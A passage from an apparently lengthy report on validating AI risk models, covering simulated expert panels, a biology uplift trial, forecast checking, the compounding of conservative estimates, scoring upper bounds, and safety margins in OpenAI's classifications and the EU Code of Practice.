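The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each gave a lowest and highest plausible score, and these ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A validator could use these benchmark results to widen the ranges. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the estimate, a range that contains the true score 39 per cent of the time must become about 3.2 times as wide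 to contain it 90 per cent of the time, and a range that contains it 80 per cent of the time must become about 1.3 times as wide. But ranges wide enough for benchmark scores may still be too narrow for estimates of how many criminals will use a future AI system.

On CyberGym, the predictions were least accurate when the hidden agent had outscored every agent the panel could see. Risk models that cover future AI systems pose the same problem, because the experts have to estimate the effects of abilities that no system has yet shown.

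### Response to evidence

If a tool uses the evidence it receives, hiding some of that evidence should make its estimates worse. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the names of the agents and benchmarks with anonymous labels but kept the numbers. The average correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within each kind of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Most of the accuracy came from the agents' names, and descriptions of the benchmarks made hardly any difference.

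The test's design partly causes the negative correlations. Suppose three agents score 10, 20 and 60 per cent, and a panel that sees only two of the scores guesses the third by averaging them. Its guesses for the three agents are 40, 35 and 15 per cent, so the weakest agent gets the highest guess. This method always reverses the order of the scores.

A tool can respond to new evidence but change its estimates too much or too little. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which experts estimated how far melting ice sheets will raise sea level. After the GPT-5.1 panel received a few years of newer measurements, its median estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. For the year 2300, under strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a few years of measurements justify lowering an estimate for 2300 by a fifth.

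Some tests of this kind need no outside data. An AI system that can solve hard tasks as well as easy ones should be at least as useful to an attacker as one that can solve only easy ones. In their ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that human experts' risk estimates always rose with task difficulty, but simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that attackers with the best AI of late 2025 would do less damage than attackers without AI.

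SaferAI traces this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges they gave. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI fits a curve whose mean is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 2 and the range is 1 to 15, so the mean is 4. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 2 with AI but narrows the range to 1 to 3, the mean falls to 2. This halves the expected loss, although the expert's best guess is that AI changes nothing. A validator can find such cases by looking for estimates whose best guess stayed the same or rose while the mean fell.

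### Agreement with expert panels

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group using AI would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate of a 25 per cent chance without AI. They then looked at five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and gave a new estimate for each, assuming it was the hardest task the AI could solve.

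The panels agreed closely on the easiest task but disagreed more on the harder ones. For the fourth task, one panel's final estimates were 55 to 60 per cent and the other's was 33 per cent. The first panel reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that could solve such problems would help them greatly. The second considered competition puzzles a poor guide to real malware development, where many problems are interconnected.

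By that stage, the first panel had only three members and the second had only two. Discussion had also brought the members' estimates closer together. One expert in the first panel raised an estimate from 40 to 55 per cent after seeing the others' estimates of 55 and 60 per cent, so the panel's final agreement does not reflect three independent judgements.

When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to simulated experts, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by an average of 5.0 points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. By the triangle inequality, GPT-5.1 differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points. The result shows that GPT-5.1 gives estimates some experts would give. If the second panel is right about puzzles, GPT-5.1 and the first panel are both much too high.

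Simulated and human experts agree less about quantities than about probabilities. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

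Lorenz and Fritz's panels also disagreed about quantities. The table gives their median estimates for the most capable AI system in the ransomware study. The last row is the product of the two medians, a rough guide to the total.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
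| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The Claude panel's total is about 19 times the GPT panel's. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap, because both mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a shortage of new victims. Reading an expert's reasons can expose a misunderstanding, but two experts can give the same reasons for very different numbers.

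### The ransom case

Panels can also disagree because they estimate different quantities. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average ransom over all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, the average for the 30 per cent of victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found that the question could be read either way.

An estimate that matches the human experts' can still be the wrong figure for the risk model. The right figure depends on whether the model's formula already includes the chance that a victim pays.

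| Formula | Ransom figure entered | Estimated ransoms per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the 30 per cent chance of payment | 550,000 dollars | 4.95 million dollars | Correct |
| Includes the 30 per cent chance of payment | 165,000 dollars | 1.49 million dollars | Too low |
| Leaves it out | 165,000 dollars | 4.95 million dollars | Correct |
| Leaves it out | 550,000 dollars | 16.5 million dollars | Too high |

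A simulated panel could therefore match the human experts perfectly and still make the estimate more than three times too high. Before comparing panels, a validator should write out what each number counts and trace how the formula uses it.

Revising the answers made the Claude panel's estimates worse. In the first round, only one of its five simulated experts used the same reading as the human experts, and it estimated $575,000. The summary of that round then described one estimate as notably higher than the rest. In the second round, this expert lowered its estimate to $275,000, which brought the panel's estimates closer together but corresponds to neither reading.

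### From benchmark scores to harm

The GPT-5.1 and Claude panels predicted benchmark scores about equally well, but their estimates of the number of criminal groups differed by a factor of 6.5. At least one of those estimates must be off by a factor of 2.5 or more. Predicting benchmark scores accurately therefore doesn't guarantee even a roughly accurate estimate of a quantity that directly affects harm.

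Predicting how many criminal groups will use a more capable AI system is very different from predicting a Cybench score. The panel can base a Cybench prediction on 19 other agents' scores on the same tasks. It has no comparable list for the number of criminal groups, which also depends on how criminals, police and victims react.

In biology, researchers have measured how much of AI's benchmark performance carries over to practical work. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The advantage was much smaller when novices worked in a laboratory.

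### An experiment on one part of a risk model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

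The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

This comparison is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them. After seeing the data, they combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

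That interval is the most useful result for a risk model. Suppose a model assumes that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task by 5. The trial is good evidence against that figure, and also against 3 or 10, but it is consistent with 1 (no effect), 1.4, 2 or even a slight hindrance. If the model used a factor of 5 to estimate an expected loss of 50 million dollars, and its formula multiplies by that factor once, using the trial's interval instead would reduce the estimate to between 7.4 and 26.2 million dollars.

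A modeller should not apply the factor for a typical task, 1.42, to every step of a longer process. Over three steps, that would give a factor of about 2.9. For completing the whole core sequence, Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates a factor of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The simple comparison of the two groups gives 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A factor of 2.9 is above the upper limit of both intervals.

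The trial also measured partial progress, which is more informative when few people finish. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. In cell culture, people with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Counting only finished work would have missed these signs that AI helped.

None of these figures applies to trained biologists, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. The upper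 limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to novices using mid-2025 models in a well-equipped laboratory, and a risk model for 2026 would need a new trial.

### Forecasts of the trial and of an epidemic

The trial also tested the people who had forecast its result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report the survey's overall forecasts for the core tasks.

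| Group | Forecast | Observed | Chance of so few completions if the forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12.0% | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 9% |
| Internet and language models | 27.0% | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Less than one in a million |

The last column assumes that each person's success was independent of the others'. The forecast for the internet group may have been reasonable and missed by chance, but the forecast for the language-model group was clearly far too high. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The overall completion rates they forecast were wrong, but the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about the ratio.

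Parry and colleagues present the forecasts as predictions made before the study, so the forecasters could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome. Hong and colleagues registered the trial publicly before participants began, and the analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They mention no such registration when they discuss the forecasts. Counting the forecasts as registered predictions would require a dated record.

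Forecasts of an actual epidemic are much harder to check. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 97 per cent if the lower figure is right and 86 per cent if the higher one is, so ten years without one would do little to show which figure is right.

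One forecast from that survey does appear to have resolved. One of the capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most of the experts did not expect before 2030. Tests of o3 suggest that AI had reached that level by 2025. The experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on the test, which is a reason to expect the higher risk sooner. But the forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated how well novices would do with AI's help, which is a reason to doubt that test scores raise the risk as much as the experts thought. Neither error shows whether 1.5 per cent is too high or too low.

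### Sensitivity analysis

Laboratory trials are slow, so validators need to choose which parts of a model to test. They can use sensitivity analysis to help them choose, changing one input at a time and recording how much the final estimate changes. Suppose the modellers consider the following input ranges plausible in the earlier ransomware example, where the expected loss with AI is 9 million dollars.

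| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Expected loss across the range (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 8 to 12 | 7.2 to 10.8 |
| Attempts per group | 30 | 15 to 60 | 4.5 to 18 |
| Chance of success | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 7.2 to 10.8 |
| Cost per success | 300,000 dollars | 250,000 to 400,000 dollars | 7.5 to 12 |

The estimate is most sensitive to the number of attempts, so measuring that number would narrow the result most. But the results in the table depend on the ranges the modellers chose. If the true cost per success were 900,000 dollars, the expected loss would be 27 million dollars, and no sensitivity analysis based on these ranges would reveal the mistake.

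Murray and colleagues also calculate how much each input contributes to an increase in risk, using Shapley values, a method for dividing a total fairly among its contributors. When a model multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of how much it grew. In the example, AI raises attempts by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 2, so the loss triples. The share for attempts is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 37 per cent, and the share for the chance of success is 63 per cent.

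Across SaferAI's nine scenarios, no single factor consistently accounted for most of the increase. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so measuring one perfectly would still leave much of it. But for eight of the nine scenarios, the analysis depends on ranges from simulated experts. In the one scenario that both people and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' ranges reflected less uncertainty.

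### Estimating the total directly or part by part

Sensitivity analysis also can't test links that the model leaves out. Such omissions are central to a dispute between SaferAI's researchers and one of their critics. The critic would skip most of the multiplication, give experts a full description of an AI system, and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year.

The critic argues that experts who estimate the total can allow for reactions that the formula omits. Profitable attacks attract more attackers. Heavy losses push companies to improve their defences, and governments may intervene if the damage is severe enough. Any of these reactions could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would. The critic also distrusts the easy agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how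 the parts combine, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones leave too much to the imagination, so two experts who give different totals may be picturing different attacks. The researchers also cite studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when they answered detailed questions, though they admit the results may not apply to this kind of model. They add that defenders could not tell from a single total which step of an attack AI makes easier.

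They are unsure whether the accuracy gained on each part is lost when the parts are multiplied together, and they think the model's biggest weakness is probably that it does not represent reactions. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. They would like to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones, but they have not compared the two methods.

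The critic has the better argument about accuracy, at least for large changes in AI, when attackers and defenders are most likely to react. But a validator who has only a total can't tell which part is wrong. The biology trial could test a factor of 5 for AI help only because someone had stated that factor separately.

Asking experts to estimate both the total and the parts that the formula multiplies can help validators find what the formula leaves out. Suppose the parts multiply to 9 million dollars, but the same experts directly estimate a total of 18 million. The validator can ask what else they included in the total. If they expect higher success rates to double the number of criminal groups, the modellers can add that effect to the formula and look for evidence of it in past ransomware campaigns.

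Researchers can also test which method is more accurate on events whose outcomes become known. They could randomly assign experts to estimate next year's ransomware losses either directly or part by part, register both sets of predictions, and repeat the comparison for several years and several kinds of attack. The results would be only a proxy for accuracy on catastrophes, but they would show which method came closer to the actual losses.

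## Judging estimates that are cautious by design

When modellers can't measure a factor, they often set it high on purpose. If AI might multiply attackers' attempts by anything from 1.5 to 4, using 4 makes the final estimate less likely to understate the danger. A validator can't judge a conservative estimate like this as if it were an ordinary one, because turning out too high isn't a sign of a fault. But developers can excuse almost any overestimate by saying they were being cautious, and an estimate they call cautious can still be too low.

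### Four kinds of caution

People use "cautious" for different kinds of statements, and each kind needs a different check. The examples continue the ransomware case, where the expected loss with AI is 9 million dollars.

| Kind of statement | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | The expected loss in 2027 is 9 million dollars | Over many cases, see whether such estimates tend to be too high or too low |
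| Upper bound | There is a 95 per cent chance that the loss will be 25 million or less | Count how often losses exceed such bounds |
| Safety margin | Some past estimates were a third too low, so add 50 per cent before comparing the estimate with a legal limit | Compare the allowance with the errors it should cover |
| Precautionary decision | Require safeguards now, because nobody can show that losses will stay below the limit | Compare the cost of needless safeguards with the cost of lacking necessary ones |

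Evaluators can test the first two directly against outcomes. The safety margin is an allowance that someone chooses, and the precautionary decision is a choice about what to do. If a developer adds the margin to the estimate and publishes 13.5 million without mentioning the 9 million or the 50 per cent, readers cannot tell whether the developer expects a loss of 13.5 million or is only allowing for one.

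"Deliberately high" is a clearer term than "conservative" for estimates that are cautious by design, because "conservative" can also mean low. Jackson and colleagues use it both ways. They write that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions, which produce high estimates, but they also warn that AI developers have incentives to present their systems' risks conservatively, meaning as low.

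An assumption can also be cautious for one result and incautious for another. In the ransomware example, the loss is 3 million dollars without AI and 9 million with it, so AI adds 6 million. If the modellers raise the baseline to 5 million to be cautious about ransomware but leave the 9 million unchanged, the loss attributed to AI falls to 4 million. A regulator who wants to know how much AI adds would then get an underestimate.

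### Cautious compared with what

Suppose an earlier tool estimates a loss of 4 million dollars and a new one estimates 6 million. The new tool's developers can truthfully call it the more cautious of the two, but if the actual loss is 10 million, its estimate is still 40 per cent too low. Conversely, if the earlier tool's designers had tripled all its estimates, a new tool could give figures half as large and still overestimate the loss.

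Regulation can run into the same problem. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, lets developers skip outside evaluations of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model can qualify if it was on the market before the chapter came out, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model that matches it is therefore about as safe as a model that may never have gone through the chapter's full assessment. Developers must allow for measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference model, but that allowance covers errors in the comparison and doesn't show that the reference model was safe.

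### How cautious inputs compound

Modest caution in each input can make the final estimate extremely cautious. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described this problem in US agencies that regulate cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how much of a substance escaped, how much people were exposed to, and how much cancer that exposure would cause, making cautious choices at each stage. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors use twice the expected value of each, their estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

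The same thing happens with upper bounds. Suppose a loss is the product of three independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and a 95th percentile three times its median. Modellers who want a 95 per cent upper bound on the loss might multiply the three 95th percentiles, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the median loss.

That figure is far too high for a 95 per cent bound, because three independent factors rarely all come out high together. The correct bound follows from adding the logarithms. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668. Variances of independent quantities add, so the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 0.668 × √3 = 1.157. This gives

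true 95th percentile = e^(1.645 × 1.157) ≈ 6.7 times the median loss

The modellers' figure of 27 lies 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. Actual losses would exceed it about once in 450 cases instead of once in 20. If the median loss is $1 million, they would report a bound of $27 million instead of the correct $6.7 million.

All of this assumes that the factors are independent. If they move together perfectly, they all reach their 95th percentiles together, and 27 is the right answer. The table shows the cases between these two extremes.

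| Correlation between the factors' logarithms | True 95th percentile (times the median) | Chance that the loss exceeds 27 times the median | Chance that it exceeds 6.7 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 2.2% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 21.5 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 1 | 27 | 5% | 17% |

Replacing 27 with 6.7 to correct for compounding could therefore make the tool unsafe. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Simulating the loss many times doesn't solve this if the simulation draws each factor separately, because it will still give 6.7 however closely the real factors are linked.

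Estimating every correlation is rarely practical, since a model with five factors has ten pairs and one with ten factors has 45. A validator can instead recalculate the bound for several plausible correlations. If bounds of 6.7 and 27 lead to the same decision, the correlation doesn't matter. If the decision changes somewhere between them, the correlation deserves more study than any single factor.

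### What an incomplete model leaves out

Cautious inputs make up for missing scenarios only if they raise the estimate by at least as much as including those scenarios would. Jackson and colleagues warn that models covering only a fraction of the possible scenarios may systematically underestimate the total risk, so many current methods may effectively give lower bounds. They consider such estimates useful for finding the main routes to harm or comparing protective measures, but less suited to setting limits or showing that a system is safe.

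Whether the total ends up too high or too low depends on two numbers:

estimated total / true total = overstatement of the modelled scenarios × share of the true total that they cover

Suppose the true loss is 20 million dollars and the modelled scenarios account for 5 million of it. Cautious inputs double that to 10 million, which is still only half the true total. The estimate overstates the loss from the modelled scenarios but understates the total loss, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. When cautious inputs double the estimate, the modelled scenarios must account for at least half of the true loss for the estimate to reach the true total.

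The nuclear industry learned from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that pessimistic assumptions don't make up for missing scenarios. Safety analysts had long tested reactor designs under such assumptions, but only for a limited list of accidents. Three Mile Island was a chain of equipment failures and human errors that was not on the list. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), traditional analysis had struggled to predict that kind of scenario, while the newer probabilistic methods suited it well.

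For harms that already occur, a validator can estimate coverage by taking recent incidents from a source the modellers did not use and calculating what share of the losses fits one of the modellers' scenarios. If the share is about two-thirds, the modellers should divide their best estimate by two-thirds. This correction is separate from the safety margin, which is for what they can't estimate, such as attacks that nobody has tried yet. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend leaving an ample buffer in the assessed risk for unforeseen kinds of failure.

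### Testing an upper bound

Outcomes should exceed a 95 per cent upper bound about one time in 20. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence against the tool if it exceeds the bound and almost no evidence for the tool if it doesn't, so a test needs many cases. In 60 independent cases, about three outcomes should exceed their bounds.

| Outcomes above the bound, out of 60 | Chance if each bound is a true 95 per cent bound | What it suggests |
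|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | The bounds are probably too high |
| 1 to 6 | 92.4% | Consistent with the claim |
| 7 or more | 3.0% | The bounds are probably too low |

The first figure is 0.95⁶⁰. With only 20 cases, even a correct set of bounds would have no exceedances 36 per cent of the time, so a clean record would show little. The compounded bound from the three-factor example, at the 99.8th percentile, would have no exceedances in 60 cases about 88 per cent of the time, so someone who counted only exceedances would usually rate it as excellent.

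A developer should specify whether the claimed coverage is 95 per cent or *at least* 95 per cent. No exceedances in 60 cases is a pass if the claim is "at least 95 per cent", but suggests that the bounds are looser than claimed if it is "95 per cent".

The bound and the outcome must also refer to the same quantity. Like SaferAI's ranges, a bound on the expected loss doesn't account for random variation from year to year. If the expected loss in the ransomware example is 9 million dollars, a bound of 10 million is correct, but a single year's loss would exceed it about a quarter of the time.

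A bound also needs its own scoring rule. Suppose three tools are tested on 20 cases, and each tool gives the same figure for every case. The actual loss is 1 million dollars in ten cases, 2 million in nine and 8 million in one. Tool A's developers present its figure as a best estimate, while the developers of B and C present theirs as 95 per cent upper bounds.

| Tool | Figure (millions) | Losses above it | Average error (millions) | Bound score |
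|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 10 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| B | 5 | 1 of 20 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| C | 27 | 0 of 20 | 25.2 | 1.26 |

On average error, A wins easily and B looks four times worse, although B's bound does exactly what its developers promised. Scoring B this way would push them to lower it until it stopped being a bound. The last column uses a rule for 95 per cent bounds:

if the loss is at or below the bound, score = 0.05 × (bound − loss)

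if the loss is above the bound, score = 0.95 × (loss − bound)

Lower scores are better. An estimate that is too low adds 19 times as much to the score as one that is too high by the same amount. A forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true 95th percentile. B now beats A, whose figure is too low half the time. It also beats C, because the rule penalises bounds that are safe only by being enormous. When losses range over several orders of magnitude, validators can apply the same rule to the logarithms of the estimates and losses, so that a few huge cases don't dominate the result.

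A number can fail as a best estimate but still pass as a bound. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial counted against a best estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 5, but it would support 5 as an upper bound for the same novices and AI models.

Nobody has 60 outcomes to check estimates of catastrophes against, so a validator has to test the developer's method on proxies, such as benchmark scores or the number of ransomware attacks next quarter. If outcomes exceed the method's bounds on these proxies 30 per cent of the time, there is little reason to trust its bounds on anything harder to predict.

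### The argument for cautious estimates

Underestimating a danger often does more harm than overestimating it. A hospital that prepares for too many casualties wastes some money and staff time, but people may die if it prepares for too few. If each dollar of underestimated loss does 19 times as much damage as a dollar of overestimated loss, the right figure to act on is the 95th percentile rather than the best estimate, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95.

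Caution also guards against undiscovered errors. Estimates of a new danger rest on little evidence, and the first measurements may miss the worst cases. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputes the charge from Congress that risk experts are overcautious. The director points out that newer environmental hazards are often no less serious than burning rivers and eye-watering smog, but harder to measure.

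Critics of cautious estimates also have trouble validating their claims. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of the cancer risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that considered only two options for each of three assumptions. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Standard EPA procedure would have used the most cautious option each time. But Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that nobody could determine which set of assumptions was best, so the analysis shows how much the estimate varies with the assumptions without establishing how wrong the EPA was.

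Their evidence is stronger where someone could check a single input. The EPA had assumed that manufacturers would use new dyes for 40 years, when the average economic life of such dyes was less than a third of that. It also gave high priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant based on emission estimates about five times higher than its final ones. These checks show which way particular assumptions were biased and by roughly how much, though not how many cancers the substances caused. Someone validating an AI risk model can realistically aim to learn the same about its assumptions.

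### What goes wrong when the caution is hidden

Nichols and Zeckhauser's central complaint about cautious estimates is that they overstate some dangers more than others, which can put the dangers in the wrong order. The ranking would still be right if every tool overstated danger by the same factor. Suppose fraud by AI agents causes an expected loss of 10 million dollars and attacks on school networks cause 4 million. One tool doubles the fraud figure to 20 million, while a tool with more cautious steps multiplies the school figure by ten, to 40 million. A regulator who could halve only one of these losses would choose the school attacks and prevent 2 million dollars of harm instead of 5 million.

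Safeguards have drawbacks, and some of these are themselves dangers. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, withholding an AI model that finds software flaws would slow down both attackers and the people who fix the flaws. A tool biases the comparison between options if it gives a deliberately high estimate of the harm from one and a best estimate for the other.

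A safety margin can hide errors in a tool's estimates. For example, if a programming mistake halves the estimates and the designers then triple them for safety, the published figures are 1.5 times the true values. Outcomes rarely exceed them, so nobody looks for the mistake. If someone later decides that tripling is excessive and cuts the factor to 1.5, the estimates will be a quarter too low.

Nichols and Zeckhauser report that the EPA's political leaders usually saw only the "plausible upper bound" of a cancer risk, although the plausible lower bound was zero in most cases. The scientists had in effect decided how cautious the policy should be, a decision that belonged to the political leaders. The Mercatus Center (2012) suggests that this may be at least as common as officials interfering with the science, which is the better-known complaint.

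Different users also need different amounts of caution. In the three-factor example with a median loss of 1 million dollars, a user for whom underestimates are 19 times as bad as overestimates should act on 6.7 million. A user for whom they are only three times as bad should act on the 75th percentile, about 2.2 million. A tool that reports only 6.7 million is of little use to the second user, who can't derive the lower figure from it without knowing how the developers calculated it.

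Underestimating an incident's consequences does more harm than overestimating them, which is a good reason to act on a high figure but not to hide the best estimate. If the best estimate is hidden, nobody can test it or notice when the margin added for caution has become too large or too small. The only argument for hiding it is that officials might ignore the margin if they saw it separately, which may sometimes be true.

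### Pessimistic and realistic analysis in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators use both cautious and best-estimate analyses, but keep them separate. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, in a deterministic analysis engineers assume a severe accident, such as a sudden loss of the water that cools the reactor, and the single worst failure of a safety system at the same time. They must show that the emergency cooling would still prevent damage to the core. The result is a yes or no, and the pessimistic assumptions provide the safety margin. A probabilistic analysis covers thousands of possible accident sequences and uses best estimates throughout, so that the result is neither too high nor too low.

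The pessimistic test sets a minimum standard for the design, while the realistic analysis shows which accidents contribute most to the risk. Pessimistic assumptions would distort that ranking, since an accident could come first only because its inputs were the most pessimistic.

Engineers also use a method called best estimate plus uncertainty, which combines realism with a margin. They run a Monte Carlo simulation of a realistic model and compare a high percentile of the results with the safety limit. The largest result from 59 independent runs has about a 95 per cent chance of lying above the model's 95th percentile, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The method avoids the compounding problem because engineers don't set every input to its worst value. But it covers only the uncertainty they put into the model. It would give 6.7 instead of 27 if they wrongly assumed independence, and it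 can't account for an accident that the model leaves out.

SaferAI's simulations already work in much the same way. An AI regulator could use them to produce realistic estimates and add a few fixed tests, such as whether a company's remaining safeguards still work after an attacker gets past the strongest one.

### Precautionary classifications at OpenAI

OpenAI sorts its models by dangerous capability, and its "High" and "Critical" levels call for extra safeguards. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On August 7, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it could not rule out the unreleased GPT-6 Astra reaching Critical. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, it classified the model as Critical.

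"Cannot rule out" is a reason for a decision and should not be read as an estimate. The phrase is equally true if the chance is 2 per cent or 60 per cent. Whether the decision makes sense depends on that chance and on the costs:

take the precaution if (chance that the model is dangerous × harm without safeguards) > cost of the safeguards

If safeguards cost 5 million dollars and would prevent 100 million dollars of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the company should add them even though the model will probably turn out not to need them. A later finding that the model was not dangerous would therefore not show that adding them was a mistake.

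A developer could make such classifications testable by recording a probability with each one and checking the calibration over many models. Astra's case can't show whether OpenAI's precautions are well judged in general, because it is a single example and OpenAI made both the first statement and the later classification.

Builders of risk-assessment tools should avoid treating precautionary labels as measurements. If a tool treats a company's precautionary "High" label as evidence that testers have established a dangerous capability, the company's caution introduces an error into the tool's estimates, and the tool's designers may then add a safety margin of their own.

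### Safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice

The Code separates the estimate from the safety margin. Developers who sign the Code begin by estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models). The estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and it may be entirely qualitative, such as "moderate". They then apply the safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

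The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take account of three sources of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | The Code's examples | What a validator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The danger itself | Capabilities that improve after the assessment | Results for successive versions of the model |
| The assessment | Tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities; the accuracy of similar assessments in the past | Registered predictions and their outcomes |
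| The safeguards | People getting round them or switching them off | Results of attempts to defeat them |

The chapter gives no number or formula for the margin. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. For the main risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. A margin could therefore be a gap between a test score and the next tier, not tied to any amount of harm. Someone would still have to show that a gap of, say, ten points on a test corresponds to a worthwhile reduction in danger.

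Validators can use a developer's past accuracy to check whether an estimate is cautious enough. Suppose a developer has made 19 registered predictions of how often its models would misbehave, and has divided each observed rate by the predicted one. If the largest ratio is 3.5, multiplying the next prediction by 3.5 gives a 95 per cent upper bound. This holds if the new case is like the old ones, because each of the 20 cases is then equally likely to have the largest ratio, so the new ratio has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding 3.5.

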